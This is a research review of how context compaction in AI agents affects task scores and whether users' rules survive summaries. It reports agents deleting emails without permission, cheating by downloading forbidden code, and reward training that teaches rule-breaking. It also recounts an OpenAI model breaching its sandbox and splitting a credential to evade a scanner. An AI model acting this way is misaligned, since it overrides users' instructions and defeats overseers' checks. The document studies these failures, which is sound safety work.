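*SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a summarizer of only 2 billion parameters. It hides about half of an old history, in blocks of roughly 512 tokens, and has a separate model reconstruct the missing parts from the summary and the text still visible. A judge scores how much of the missing content the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The summarizer's reward is the sum of these two scores, averaged over the hidden blocks, minus a small penalty for length. For example, if the reconstruction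 recovers 60% of the content and 80% of it is correct, the reward is 1.4 before the penalty. Training doesn't involve the agent or the outcome of any task.

They then used the same summarizer with five agents, without retraining any of them. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with compaction at 32,000 tokens.

| Agent | Full history | Agent's own summaries | SumOne's summaries |
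|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 63% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 63% | 52% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 54% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 61% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 66% | 74% |

SumOne's summaries beat the agents' own by three to eight points, although every agent was either much larger than the summarizer or a commercial product. The advantage was less consistent across harnesses. On a web-search benchmark, SumOne gained seven points in OpenHands, four in OpenCode and one in DeepSeek's harness, and tied in Codex.

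With Qwen3.5-35B, SumOne cut the estimated cost per coding task from $0.286 to $0.071. The estimate overstates the saving because it ignores providers' discounts for text they have already processed, which lower the cost most when the full history is kept.

Training the agent still helps when SumOne writes the summaries. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained the Qwen agent by reinforcement learning with compaction included, its coding score rose from 59% to 68% with SumOne's summaries and from 56% to 65% with its own. On this benchmark, training added nine points with either summarizer, and SumOne added three with or without training. The nine points include the general benefit of reinforcement learning, which can't be separated out because the paper has no agent trained on full histories for comparison.

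A small experiment also suggests that summaries can be a poor choice when training across a compaction boundary. In *Agent-R1*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school-level math problems from GSM8K, using three ways of handling its history. Keeping only the question and the latest tool output and analysis worked better than keeping everything or using summaries. Each method was the same in training and testing, so the result is evidence against summaries by a weak model, not against training across a boundary. School math problems also seldom need a long history, and Cheng and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general case against summaries.

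### Stronger models and later triggers

The case for native training is weaker when the agent is more capable or compacts less often. Besides moving the compaction trigger, Salle and colleagues compared ordinary summaries, which the agent writes itself, with four alternatives, such as saving the full history to a file the agent could consult. No alternative did better, and some did much worse with particular models. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not lower Claude Opus 4.6's. Developers who add compaction after training therefore have to test it with each model, and for a strong model an ordinary summary may be good enough.

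Compacting at a low token count doesn't have to lower scores much. *CliffCompaction* (2026) presents a compaction method for coding agents and reports that Kimi K2.6 solved 73.9% of SWE-bench Verified with its full window and 73.3% when compacting at 32,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model scored 59.2% with the full window, 61.4% with this method, and 55.5% with the harness's own summaries. The agents in SumOne's test lost 7 to 13 points at the same trigger when they wrote their own summaries. The harnesses and models differ, but the contrast suggests that some of the loss people attribute to a lack of compaction training comes from how the harness compacts.

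For task performance, training across compaction boundaries is worth the effort mainly when a developer controls the model, expects it to compact often and would train it with reinforcement learning anyway. CompactionRL took 1,472 GPU-hours to train the larger model, slightly less than SUPO. A developer who can't retrain the model can still get much of the benefit by using a better summarizer or triggering compaction later. The size of training's remaining advantage is unknown for the most capable models, because the controlled comparisons all use small or mid-sized open models.

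## What happens to a user's rules when the history is summarised?

Task scores don't show whether an agent still follows the user's rules after compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested this with an email assistant. They asked it to go through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. When the team repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13.

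The agent ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model by OpenAI. The inbox held 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, so the agent couldn't read every email before compaction. The delete tool had no approval step, so the user's rule was the only safeguard. After compaction, the agent received the summary and a short message, such as "Keep going", that never included permission to delete.

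The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). In one published example, the summary left out the rule and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Changes like this might explain why repeating the rule didn't stop all the deletions, since the agent's goal then conflicted with the rule. In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote its own statement of approval. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool.

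The team produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 runs with five different messages, so the experiment covers only 20 summaries, five of which kept the rule. The team also didn't continue any run past 100,000 tokens with its full history. The agent might therefore have started deleting late in the task anyway, although the drop from 30 to 13 suggests that the missing rule was a large part of the cause.

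### The incident behind the experiment

The experiment imitates an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting her emails in bulk. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that her inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction during the compaction.

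Yue had first tried the agent on a small inbox, where it worked well. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that she later admitted to a "rookie mistake". She said only the large inbox triggered compaction, so the earlier test could not have shown how the agent would behave after compaction.

Compaction may not be the whole explanation. The agent kept deleting while Yue sent messages such as "Stop don't do anything", and the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain that. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* adds that the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts, so its history also contained real permission to act. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had deleted the "be proactive" instructions she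 could find in the agent's files, but wrote that she might have missed something.

### How often summaries keep a rule

Wang and colleagues also measured how often different compactors keep rules like Yue's. They wrote 15 rules, three for each of five categories:

- what the agent may do, such as not sending emails on the user's behalf
- what information it may use or reveal, such as not opening a confidential folder
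- how it should work, such as searching the web before answering
- which of several acceptable options it should choose, such as metric units
- what its replies should look like, such as bullet points only

The team put one rule at a time into the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then compacted the history. The histories came from tool-using agents, long research runs and ordinary chats. GPT-5.4 judged whether the compacted history still stated the rule, and its verdicts matched a human's on all 50 examples that both checked. The table shows how often each compactor kept the rule.

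| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
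| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

According to the abstract, compactors keep 17% of the rules on average, which matches the plain average of these 24 figures. That average depends heavily on which compactors the team included, and the first two methods had almost no chance of keeping a rule from the first message. The rows for language-model summaries average 23%, and GPT-5.4-mini alone averages 50%, even though the team gave it longer histories, of 220,000 tokens.

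The summarization prompt also affects how many rules survive. Anthropic's short default prompt, described earlier, doesn't mention the user's rules. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, includes a section for constraints and preferences. The Pi prompt helped with tool use and research but not with chats, where GPT-5.4-mini kept far fewer rules with it. In a separate test on the chats, the team added an instruction to Anthropic's prompt to preserve every rule that should govern later responses. Even then, GPT-OSS-120B kept only 24.8% of the rules and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 37.6%.

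The chats are the least realistic histories, because the team made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations. A summarizer could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as irrelevant by the last. But the 100,000-token research histories were unbroken runs, and every open model lost most of the rules in those too.

Retention was much higher with shorter histories, reaching about 90% for tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. The summaries hardly grew with the history. GPT-OSS-120B with the Pi prompt wrote 533 tokens on average for a history of 10,000 tokens and 631 for one of 100,000. With a longer history, the summary therefore has to fit the user's rules and much more other material into nearly the same space.

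Retention also depends on where the rule appears. In the 100,000-token tool-use histories, the same compactor kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues think this is because later rules are closer to the request for a summary. Users often give their rules at the start of a session, where a summary is most likely to lose them. Labeling a rule as important raised retention from 24% to 38% with this compactor, and repeating rules helped up to about 30 repetitions.

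Wang and colleagues then tested whether a model would follow the rule by having it choose between a response that complied and one that didn't. On the tool-use histories, GPT-OSS-120B chose the compliant response 46% of the time with no rule and 65% with the rule in the full history. After an open model compacted the history, the best result was 61%. When the team added the rule after the summary, compliance rose to about 98%.

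The 65% shows that a long history can make a model less likely to follow a rule even without compaction, which fits Gamage's finding about diluted attention. A short context that states the rule can therefore lead to better compliance than the full history. The pattern was similar in a test with six of the rules where the model was free to write a response or call a tool. Compliance was 73% with the full history, 32% after compaction and almost 100% with the rule added back.

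### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* tests whether an agent still follows a rule when it gets a forbidden request soon after compaction. Each session starts with a rule, continues with unrelated work, and ends with a request that would break the rule. For example, company policy forbids emailing anyone outside the company, and the user asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. A program, rather than a model, checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action.

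The main experiment covers seven models, nine rules and seven conditions, with three repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,323 sessions. With the rule in the full history, no model broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%, and it varied widely by model:

| Model | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 41% |
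| Qwen3.6-27B | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% |

In sessions that never included the rule, the violation rate was 47%. Many of the requests are tasks that an agent would normally carry out, so an agent that has lost the rule has little reason to refuse.

Whether agents broke the rule depended on whether the summary kept it. A judge model checked 405 compacted sessions from five of the models. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. In a smaller check, three judge models voted on 81 sessions, and the corresponding rates were 0% and 40%, although one of the three labeled every summary as having dropped the rule.

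A further test with GLM-5.1 gives stronger evidence that omitting a rule from the summary causes the model to break it. The model never broke the rule with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for organization-specific rules, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English. The increase was 6 points for safety norms that models learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. A summary can omit either kind of rule, but a model can still follow a norm it learned in training. A user's own rules usually resemble the organization-specific ones, because a model can't learn from training that a particular user wants to approve every deletion.

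Three models in the study wrote summaries for one another, to separate the summarizer's effect on violations from the agent's. The table shows violation rates for the five organization-specific rules.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The choice of summarizer made the bigger difference. Averaged over the three agents, the violation rate was 60% with DeepSeek's summaries, 53% with Claude's and 9% with GLM's. GLM-5.1 had seemed the safest agent in the main experiment because it was working from its own summaries. With either of the other models' summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of sessions.

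With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rule in 93% of sessions and Claude in 33%, though each figure comes from only 15 sessions. The agent therefore mattered as well as the summarizer, and the paper's conclusion that violations follow only the summarizer is slightly too strong. Still, the result means that a developer can change an agent's conduct considerably by changing only its summarizer, and that native training would help only if it improved how the summary handles the user's rules.

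The 30% figure partly reflects deliberately short summaries. Tightening the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. The real summaries described earlier ran to 1,000 tokens or more, so a single compaction in practice may do less damage than the main experiment suggests. But long runs involve repeated compaction, and in another test violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

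The location of a rule matters more than its wording. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it increased violations by 50 points when the rule was in a user's instruction, 45 when it was in the agent's memory and 33 when it was in a tool result. Storing rules outside the summary is therefore a partial remedy, if the harness can identify them. An attacker who can add text to an agent's context can also make a summary more likely to omit a rule.

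The effect also appeared with the official summarization component of LangMem, a widely used memory library for agents. DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 sessions and GLM-5.1 in 70%. But all these sessions, like those in the main experiment, were designed so that the forbidden request came after the summary could have dropped the rule. The rates therefore describe how agents behave when a lost rule matters, and don't measure how often that happens in ordinary work.

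### Scores hold while rules disappear

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on tasks that can take hours. The agents reproduced research papers (PaperBench), rebuilt existing programs without seeing their source code (ProgramBench) and trained small language models (PostTrainBench). The compaction trigger made little difference to scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. At the lowest trigger, Opus compacted about 5 times per run, compared with 15 or more for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. At the highest trigger, all three averaged two or fewer.

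GPT-5.4's scores didn't fall even in runs with 16 or more compactions, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex's began to decline at about eight. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely compacted, so its steady scores are little evidence of how compaction affects it.

Differences between compaction methods appeared mainly on PaperBench. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries, Opus did about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score dropped by 0.16, to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell by more than half, to 0.18. Salle and colleagues suggest that Opus may have done better because Anthropic makes both Opus and Haiku. Giving the agent a file with its full history lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score to about 0.24, even though this only added information. Clearing old tool results left all the models close to their usual PaperBench scores.

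The agents' rules held up much worse than their scores. In ProgramBench, the first user message contains three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summarization prompt included a request for constraints that should persist, on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

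Each summary is based on the one before it, so the agent can't recover a rule once it is lost. But part of the rise is probably because only some runs last long enough to reach a tenth compaction. The GPT models compacted most often and also lost the most rules, so they have more influence on the later averages.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
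| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

A judge model produced these counts. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, the judge had usually counted a rule as present when the researcher hadn't, so slightly more rules may have been lost than the counts show.

Some agents cheated, for example by downloading the original program's source code. The main text of the paper treats this as separate from rule loss because the cheating began before the first compaction. The more detailed analysis in the appendix supports this for Claude Opus 4.6, where 10 of 12 cheating runs broke a rule before any compaction, but the same was true of only 1 of 11 runs for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

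For the two GPT models, most cheating began after a summary had dropped the relevant rule. This is weak evidence that losing the rule caused the cheating, because the models' summaries dropped most of the rules at almost every compaction, so a rule was likely to be missing already whenever the models cheated.

Salle and colleagues also recalculated the scores on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, however often the agent compacted. The adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. Longer runs also give an agent more chances to break a rule, so compaction may not be the cause. Still, ordinary scores can fail to reflect differences in how often agents break rules.

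To study real users, the team took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents. They used a model to find 269 requirements that users had given before a compaction, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

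An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has already written, but those files usually don't show that the user wanted to review each step or keep one folder unchanged. The figures for these instructions are uncertain because only 39 of the 269 requirements were about how to work. The overall loss was 24.5% when measured with a second judge model, instead of 19%.

### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

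The summarizer is probably the biggest reason the two studies differ. In ProgramBench, with the same three rules and the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% of the rules, GPT-5.4 kept 41% and GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. These differences cover almost the whole gap between the two studies. The 17% comes from small and mid-sized models and from methods that don't summarize at all, while the 81% comes from sessions in Claude Code.

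The studies also counted different things. More than a third of the SWE-chat requirements described features to build, which summaries almost always kept. Without these, the SWE-chat figure is closer to that of Wang and colleagues, but summaries still kept about 64% of instructions about how to work.

Another difference is that Wang and colleagues normally put the rule in the first message, while SWE-chat users could add requirements at any time, including just before compaction. The standard for counting a rule as kept was also looser in SWE-chat, where the judge accepted requirements that a summary clearly implied. Wang and colleagues' judge accepted a paraphrase but required the summary to state the rule as an instruction.

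The artificial histories seem to explain less. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 rules that people had written in real software issues on GitHub, using as histories the coding runs in which agents had resolved those issues. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these rules, which is still far below 81%, even though the rules were natural and the histories unbroken.

Neither figure is a general estimate of how often compaction preserves rules. To know whether their agents will keep a user's rules, developers have to test their own summarizer and prompt, at the length and number of compactions they expect in use.

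### How often a lost rule becomes a broken one

The results also differ in how often agents broke a rule after a summary left it out. The *Governance Decay* figures are in the row for forbidden requests.

| Test | Broken after the summary dropped the rule | Broken after the summary kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inbox experiment | 28 of 75 sessions (37%) | 2 of 25 sessions (8%) |
| Forbidden requests | 38% of 315 sessions | 0% of 90 sessions |
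| SWE-chat | 7 of 24 requirements (29%) | 26 of 137 requirements (19%) |
| ProgramBench | 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) |

Each case in ProgramBench covers one rule between two consecutive compactions. The violation rates are low partly because the agent has no reason to break the rule in many of these cases. All 26 violations were of the ban on using the internet. In the first two tests, by contrast, the agent was either already working on the emails the rule protected or received a request that directly conflicted with the rule.

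The SWE-chat figures exclude requirements that never became relevant again, including half of those the summaries dropped. In both SWE-chat and ProgramBench, agents broke dropped rules more often than kept ones, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The difference in SWE-chat was largest for instructions about how to work, where agents broke 4 of the 7 dropped instructions and 3 of the 19 kept ones.

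In SWE-chat, 26 of the 33 violations involved requirements that the summary had kept, so missing requirements don't explain most of the violations. In some of these cases, the agent failed to build a feature as requested, which is less serious than deleting a user's emails.

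## Does reward teach a model to carry the rules across?

Most research methods for native training reward an agent only for finishing its task. Li and colleagues gave CompactionRL no separate reward for good summaries, because a hand-designed measure might not capture which details help an agent continue. That is a reasonable choice for raising task scores, but it means that leaving a user's rule out of a summary is penalized only if the agent later breaks the rule and its score drops as a result.

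Suppose a user asks a coding agent to speed up a slow report without changing the database. The first summary leaves out the restriction. The agent adds an index to the database, the tests pass, and the attempt gets a reward of 1. If most other attempts at the task failed, the update makes everything the agent wrote more probable, including the faulty summary. In another attempt, the summary might keep the restriction, and the agent might look for a fix in the code, run out of turns and get a reward of 0. The update would then make that summary less probable.

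### A toy calculation

Let *f* be the share of training attempts that test the rule, meaning that the agent has an occasion to break it after compaction and the grader checks whether it did. Let *v* be the added chance of a breach when the summary omits the rule, *c* the reward lost for a breach, and *k* the reward given up by spending part of the summary on the rule. Omitting the rule costs *f* × *v* × *c* on average, so keeping it pays when

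f × v × c > k.

The breach rates in *Governance Decay*, 38% without the rule in the summary and 0% with it, give *v* = 0.38. Suppose a breach cancels the whole reward for a solved task (*c* = 1), and the rule takes space from a detail that would have saved one attempt in 500 (*k* = 0.002). Then *f* must exceed 0.002 / 0.38, or about 0.5%. Other experiments give different values of *v*:

| Experiment | Added chance of a breach (*v*) | Smallest *f* at which keeping the rule pays |
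|---|---|---|
| *The Missing Boundary* | 0.87 | 0.2% |
| *Governance Decay* | 0.38 | 0.5% |
| Inbox experiment | 0.29 | 0.7% |
| SWE-chat | 0.10 | 2.0% |

Even with the SWE-chat figure, only one attempt in 50 would have to test the rule for keeping it to increase the reward. But a pure task reward includes no check for breaches, so *f* is zero and keeping the rule doesn't increase the reward, however likely a breach becomes. The exception is a rule whose breach makes the task fail, such as a ban on changing a file that the tests need. If *k* is also close to zero, training favors neither keeping nor breaking the rule, and the model should keep about as many rules as before.

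Passing the threshold may not be enough, because the gain in reward also has to be large enough to detect amid the noise. With *v* = 0.38 and *f* = 1%, keeping the rule raises the average reward by only 0.0018. If about half of all attempts succeed, the reward for one attempt has a standard deviation of 0.5. We would then need about 154,000 attempts with the rule in the summary, and as many without it, to reduce the sampling error of the comparison to 0.0018. Li and colleagues used 11,092 attempts in total to train their larger model. With *f* = 25%, the gain is 0.093 and 58 attempts of each kind would be enough. This estimate is rough because a model could learn about many rules at once, but it suggests that developers need far more rule-testing tasks than passing the threshold requires.

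Such tasks are hard to produce because the rules come from people, who often add them partway through a session. Cursor writes that the user is the hardest part of Composer's production environment to simulate, much harder than the computer. Cursor therefore also trains on real use. That could raise *f*, since a real user who notices the agent breaking a rule may object.

### Rewards for the summary itself

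A developer could reward the summary directly, but that doesn't necessarily protect rules either. SumOne, the small summarizer by Zhang and colleagues, earns its reward when another model can reconstruct hidden blocks of the history from the summary. In a 32,000-token history, about 31 blocks of 512 tokens are hidden. A 20-token rule makes up 4% of its block. If the judge weighs content by length, omitting the rule lowers the average score by about 0.0013 when that block is hidden and doesn't change it otherwise. This penalty has an advantage over a task reward because it doesn't depend on anyone testing the rule, but it is tiny and would be the same for omitting 20 tokens of an old test log.

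Jiang and colleagues use a more promising divergence reward, which compares the agent's behavior with and without the full history. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) applies a similar idea to a separate summarizer. If an agent would refuse to delete emails with the full history in view but deletes them after reading the summary, its probabilities in the two cases differ sharply and the summary gets a low score. Nobody has to write a penalty for that particular rule. But the training tasks still have to contain rules that affect what the agent does. The agent with its full history is also an imperfect standard, because Wang and colleagues found that a model can neglect a rule even then.

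### When breaking the rule raises the score

The toy calculation assumes that a breach doesn't help with the task, but skipping an approval step or using a forbidden shortcut often does. Suppose such a shortcut is available in a share *h* of attempts and adds *g* to the task reward. Keeping the rule then pays only when

v × (f × c − h × g) > k.

With *h* = 5% and *g* = 0.2, the smallest useful *f* in the *Governance Decay* example rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. With a pure task reward, the left side is negative, so training favors summaries that omit the rule.

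*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested how this kind of incentive affects an agent's conduct, though without compaction. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, had to complete jobs using its own computation and a limited number of external requests. The instructions stated the limit, but the tools did not enforce it, and extra requests produced more genuine work and a higher reward. One copy of the model trained on the task reward alone. Another lost 1 point whenever it broke a stated requirement. The table gives results from 48 attempts per condition, with work on a scale where 1 is the full amount.

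| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a stated requirement | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the tight limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done when the user allowed more requests | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The first model learned to break a rule that was in its context. With compaction, it could also earn that reward by leaving the limit out of its summary. Attempts that did so would tend to make more requests, do more work and score higher, so the update would reinforce the omission. This is an inference from Shen's result, because his agents never had to summarize anything.

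The model learned to break the limit even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded doing so. With that mix, 18.8% of test attempts broke the limit and earned more than any compliant strategy could, compared with 81.3% when every training task rewarded a breach. Further training on the mix raised the 18.8% to 97.9%.

The penalty result is encouraging because the agent became more compliant and still did more work than before training. Shen also derives that the penalty must exceed the gap between the best reward available through a breach and the best reward available without one. A developer could apply the same penalty to attempts that cross a compaction boundary, and it would then lower the probability of the summary along with everything else in the attempt. This would require a program that can detect each breach from the agent's actions, which is easy for a spending limit but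 harder for a request to keep changes simple.

### Could the skill generalize to rules?

A defender of native training can reply that each behavior doesn't need its own reward, because a model that learns to write down what it will need later may also learn to include the user's rules.

Li and colleagues' assessment of summary quality offers some support. Claude Opus 5 scored the summaries on five measures, including "requirement fidelity", which covers task requirements, constraints and acceptance criteria. This score averaged 3.67 out of 5 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 4.00 after CompactionRL, the largest improvement of the five, without any reward for keeping constraints.

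However, the requirements in SWE-bench Verified mostly describe what the repaired code must do. The tests check many of them, so a summary that dropped one could well lower the reward. The harness also repeated the original task in every summarization prompt and asked for all the user's messages and explicit requests, so the model could copy the requirements from the repeated task. A rule given mid-session would appear only in the history or in an earlier summary. Li and colleagues don't give a margin of error for this score, and they didn't count how many rules the summaries kept or the agents broke.

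They also describe a recurring fault that fits the reward argument, in which some of the weaker summaries listed the task as finished because the tests had passed, although the code still violated an explicit requirement.

Shen's other experiments show that compliance can carry over to new situations when training rewards it. Shen took models trained on tasks with resource limits and tested them on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the evidence needed for a release changed during the work. The model trained with the penalty finished without a breach in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone. Some of this gap may reflect harm from the task-only training rather than a benefit from the penalty. The result also doesn't show that task rewards alone would produce compliance, because the training had explicitly rewarded it.

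How well such training carries over also depends on its content. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in situations much like the test reduced bad conduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment. By analogy, rewarding a model for restating a few stock rules might teach it only those rules, while teaching it why a user's instructions still apply after the history is gone might work more widely. However, the experiments did not involve summaries.

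Kutasov and colleagues also found that improvements in behavior survived later reinforcement learning, so Shen's result is not inevitable. But they tested norms that a model can learn once and apply everywhere, unlike a particular user's rules.

### What the differences between models can show

In the ProgramBench runs by Salle and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. At least one rule was missing from 99% of GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries, 90% of GPT-5.4's and 43% of Opus's. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.4 to support compaction, so such training doesn't guarantee that a model will restate the user's rules. We can't tell from these figures whether the training helped or hurt, because we don't know how GPT-5.4 would have done without it.

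The models also differ in too many other ways. They come from two companies, the GPT models compacted more often, and Salle and colleagues ran Opus at its maximum reasoning setting but both GPT models at medium.

All three models worked in OpenCode, a harness that neither company controls. OpenCode removes the user's messages at each boundary, whereas OpenAI's own service kept them, according to its older documentation. A model trained with those messages kept would not have needed to repeat them in its summaries, and leaving them out would cause problems only in a harness that deletes them. This is speculation about how OpenAI trained the models, but a mismatch between harnesses could explain a poor result in OpenCode.

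Salle and colleagues offer two explanations for why GPT-5.3-Codex copes worse with frequent compaction. Newer models may write better summaries, or models with million-token windows may have been trained more on continuing after compaction. Their data can't distinguish between the two. They also suggest that rules disappear before other material because a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly.

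A task-only reward would strengthen that tendency but may not have caused it. The small open models that Wang and colleagues tested also lost most of the rules, and asking for a handover note may be enough to produce the same priorities. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model with and without compaction, run them in the same harness with a user's rule in every session, and count how many summaries include the rule. Li and colleagues already have suitable pairs of models.

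### OpenAI's account of long-running models

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) claims that training can improve a model's memory for instructions. It describes an unreleased general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

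In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then published its results. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method.

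In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments, reassembled them while its program was running, and wrote openly that it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not.

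Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from these incidents, added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it, and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts". OpenAI says this training produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts".

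If that is right, targeted training can make an instruction given early in a run last. The claim also implies that OpenAI's earlier training had not achieved this as a side effect, which fits the toy calculation. But OpenAI makes the claim in one sentence, without describing the training tasks or the reward, and gives no rates from before and after the training.

OpenAI's account also doesn't mention compaction. The model's weaker memory could mean that summaries dropped the instructions, that it paid less attention to them in a long unbroken history, or both, and these problems call for different training. The Slack case is also unclear. The model could reread the contest's instructions in files, but the order to use only Slack may have been only in the conversation. Compaction could therefore have removed the Slack order and left the contest's instructions available, but OpenAI doesn't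 report that this happened.

OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it hadn't timed out. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after access resumed, but that record reflects all the changes together, so it can't show how much the training contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later said of a different model that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

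### Would people still be able to read the summaries?

Optimization also affects how summaries are written, but the two best-documented cases don't show a consistent effect on length. CompactionRL's summaries grew longer and more detailed during training. Composer's are about a fifth as long as those from Cursor's tuned prompt, but Cassano and Rush are comparing two methods, so we can't tell whether Composer's summaries got shorter during training.

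The rewards probably explain some of the difference. In CompactionRL, a longer summary has little downside beyond the space it takes up in the next window, whereas Cursor's effort penalty counts tokens. The prompts also differ. Li and colleagues ask for nine kinds of content, while Cursor asks for little more than a summary. In the toy calculation, this means a higher *k* for Composer, where each line has to be more useful to be worth including.

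A summary's length doesn't show whether it includes the rules. The one Composer summary that Cassano and Rush publish has headings for the user's goal, the work done, errors, remaining problems and file paths, but none for rules. It repeats the user's request to use a particular drawing file. The task contained no rule about conduct, so the example can't show whether Composer would have kept one.

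Too much pressure for brevity can make summaries less useful. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, a summarizer trained for 40 steps on a length penalty alone produced summaries with a median length of 139 tokens, and accuracy fell by 11.2 points. A task reward would correct that kind of damage because it lowers the score, but would not correct summaries that had become hard for people to follow while remaining useful to the model.

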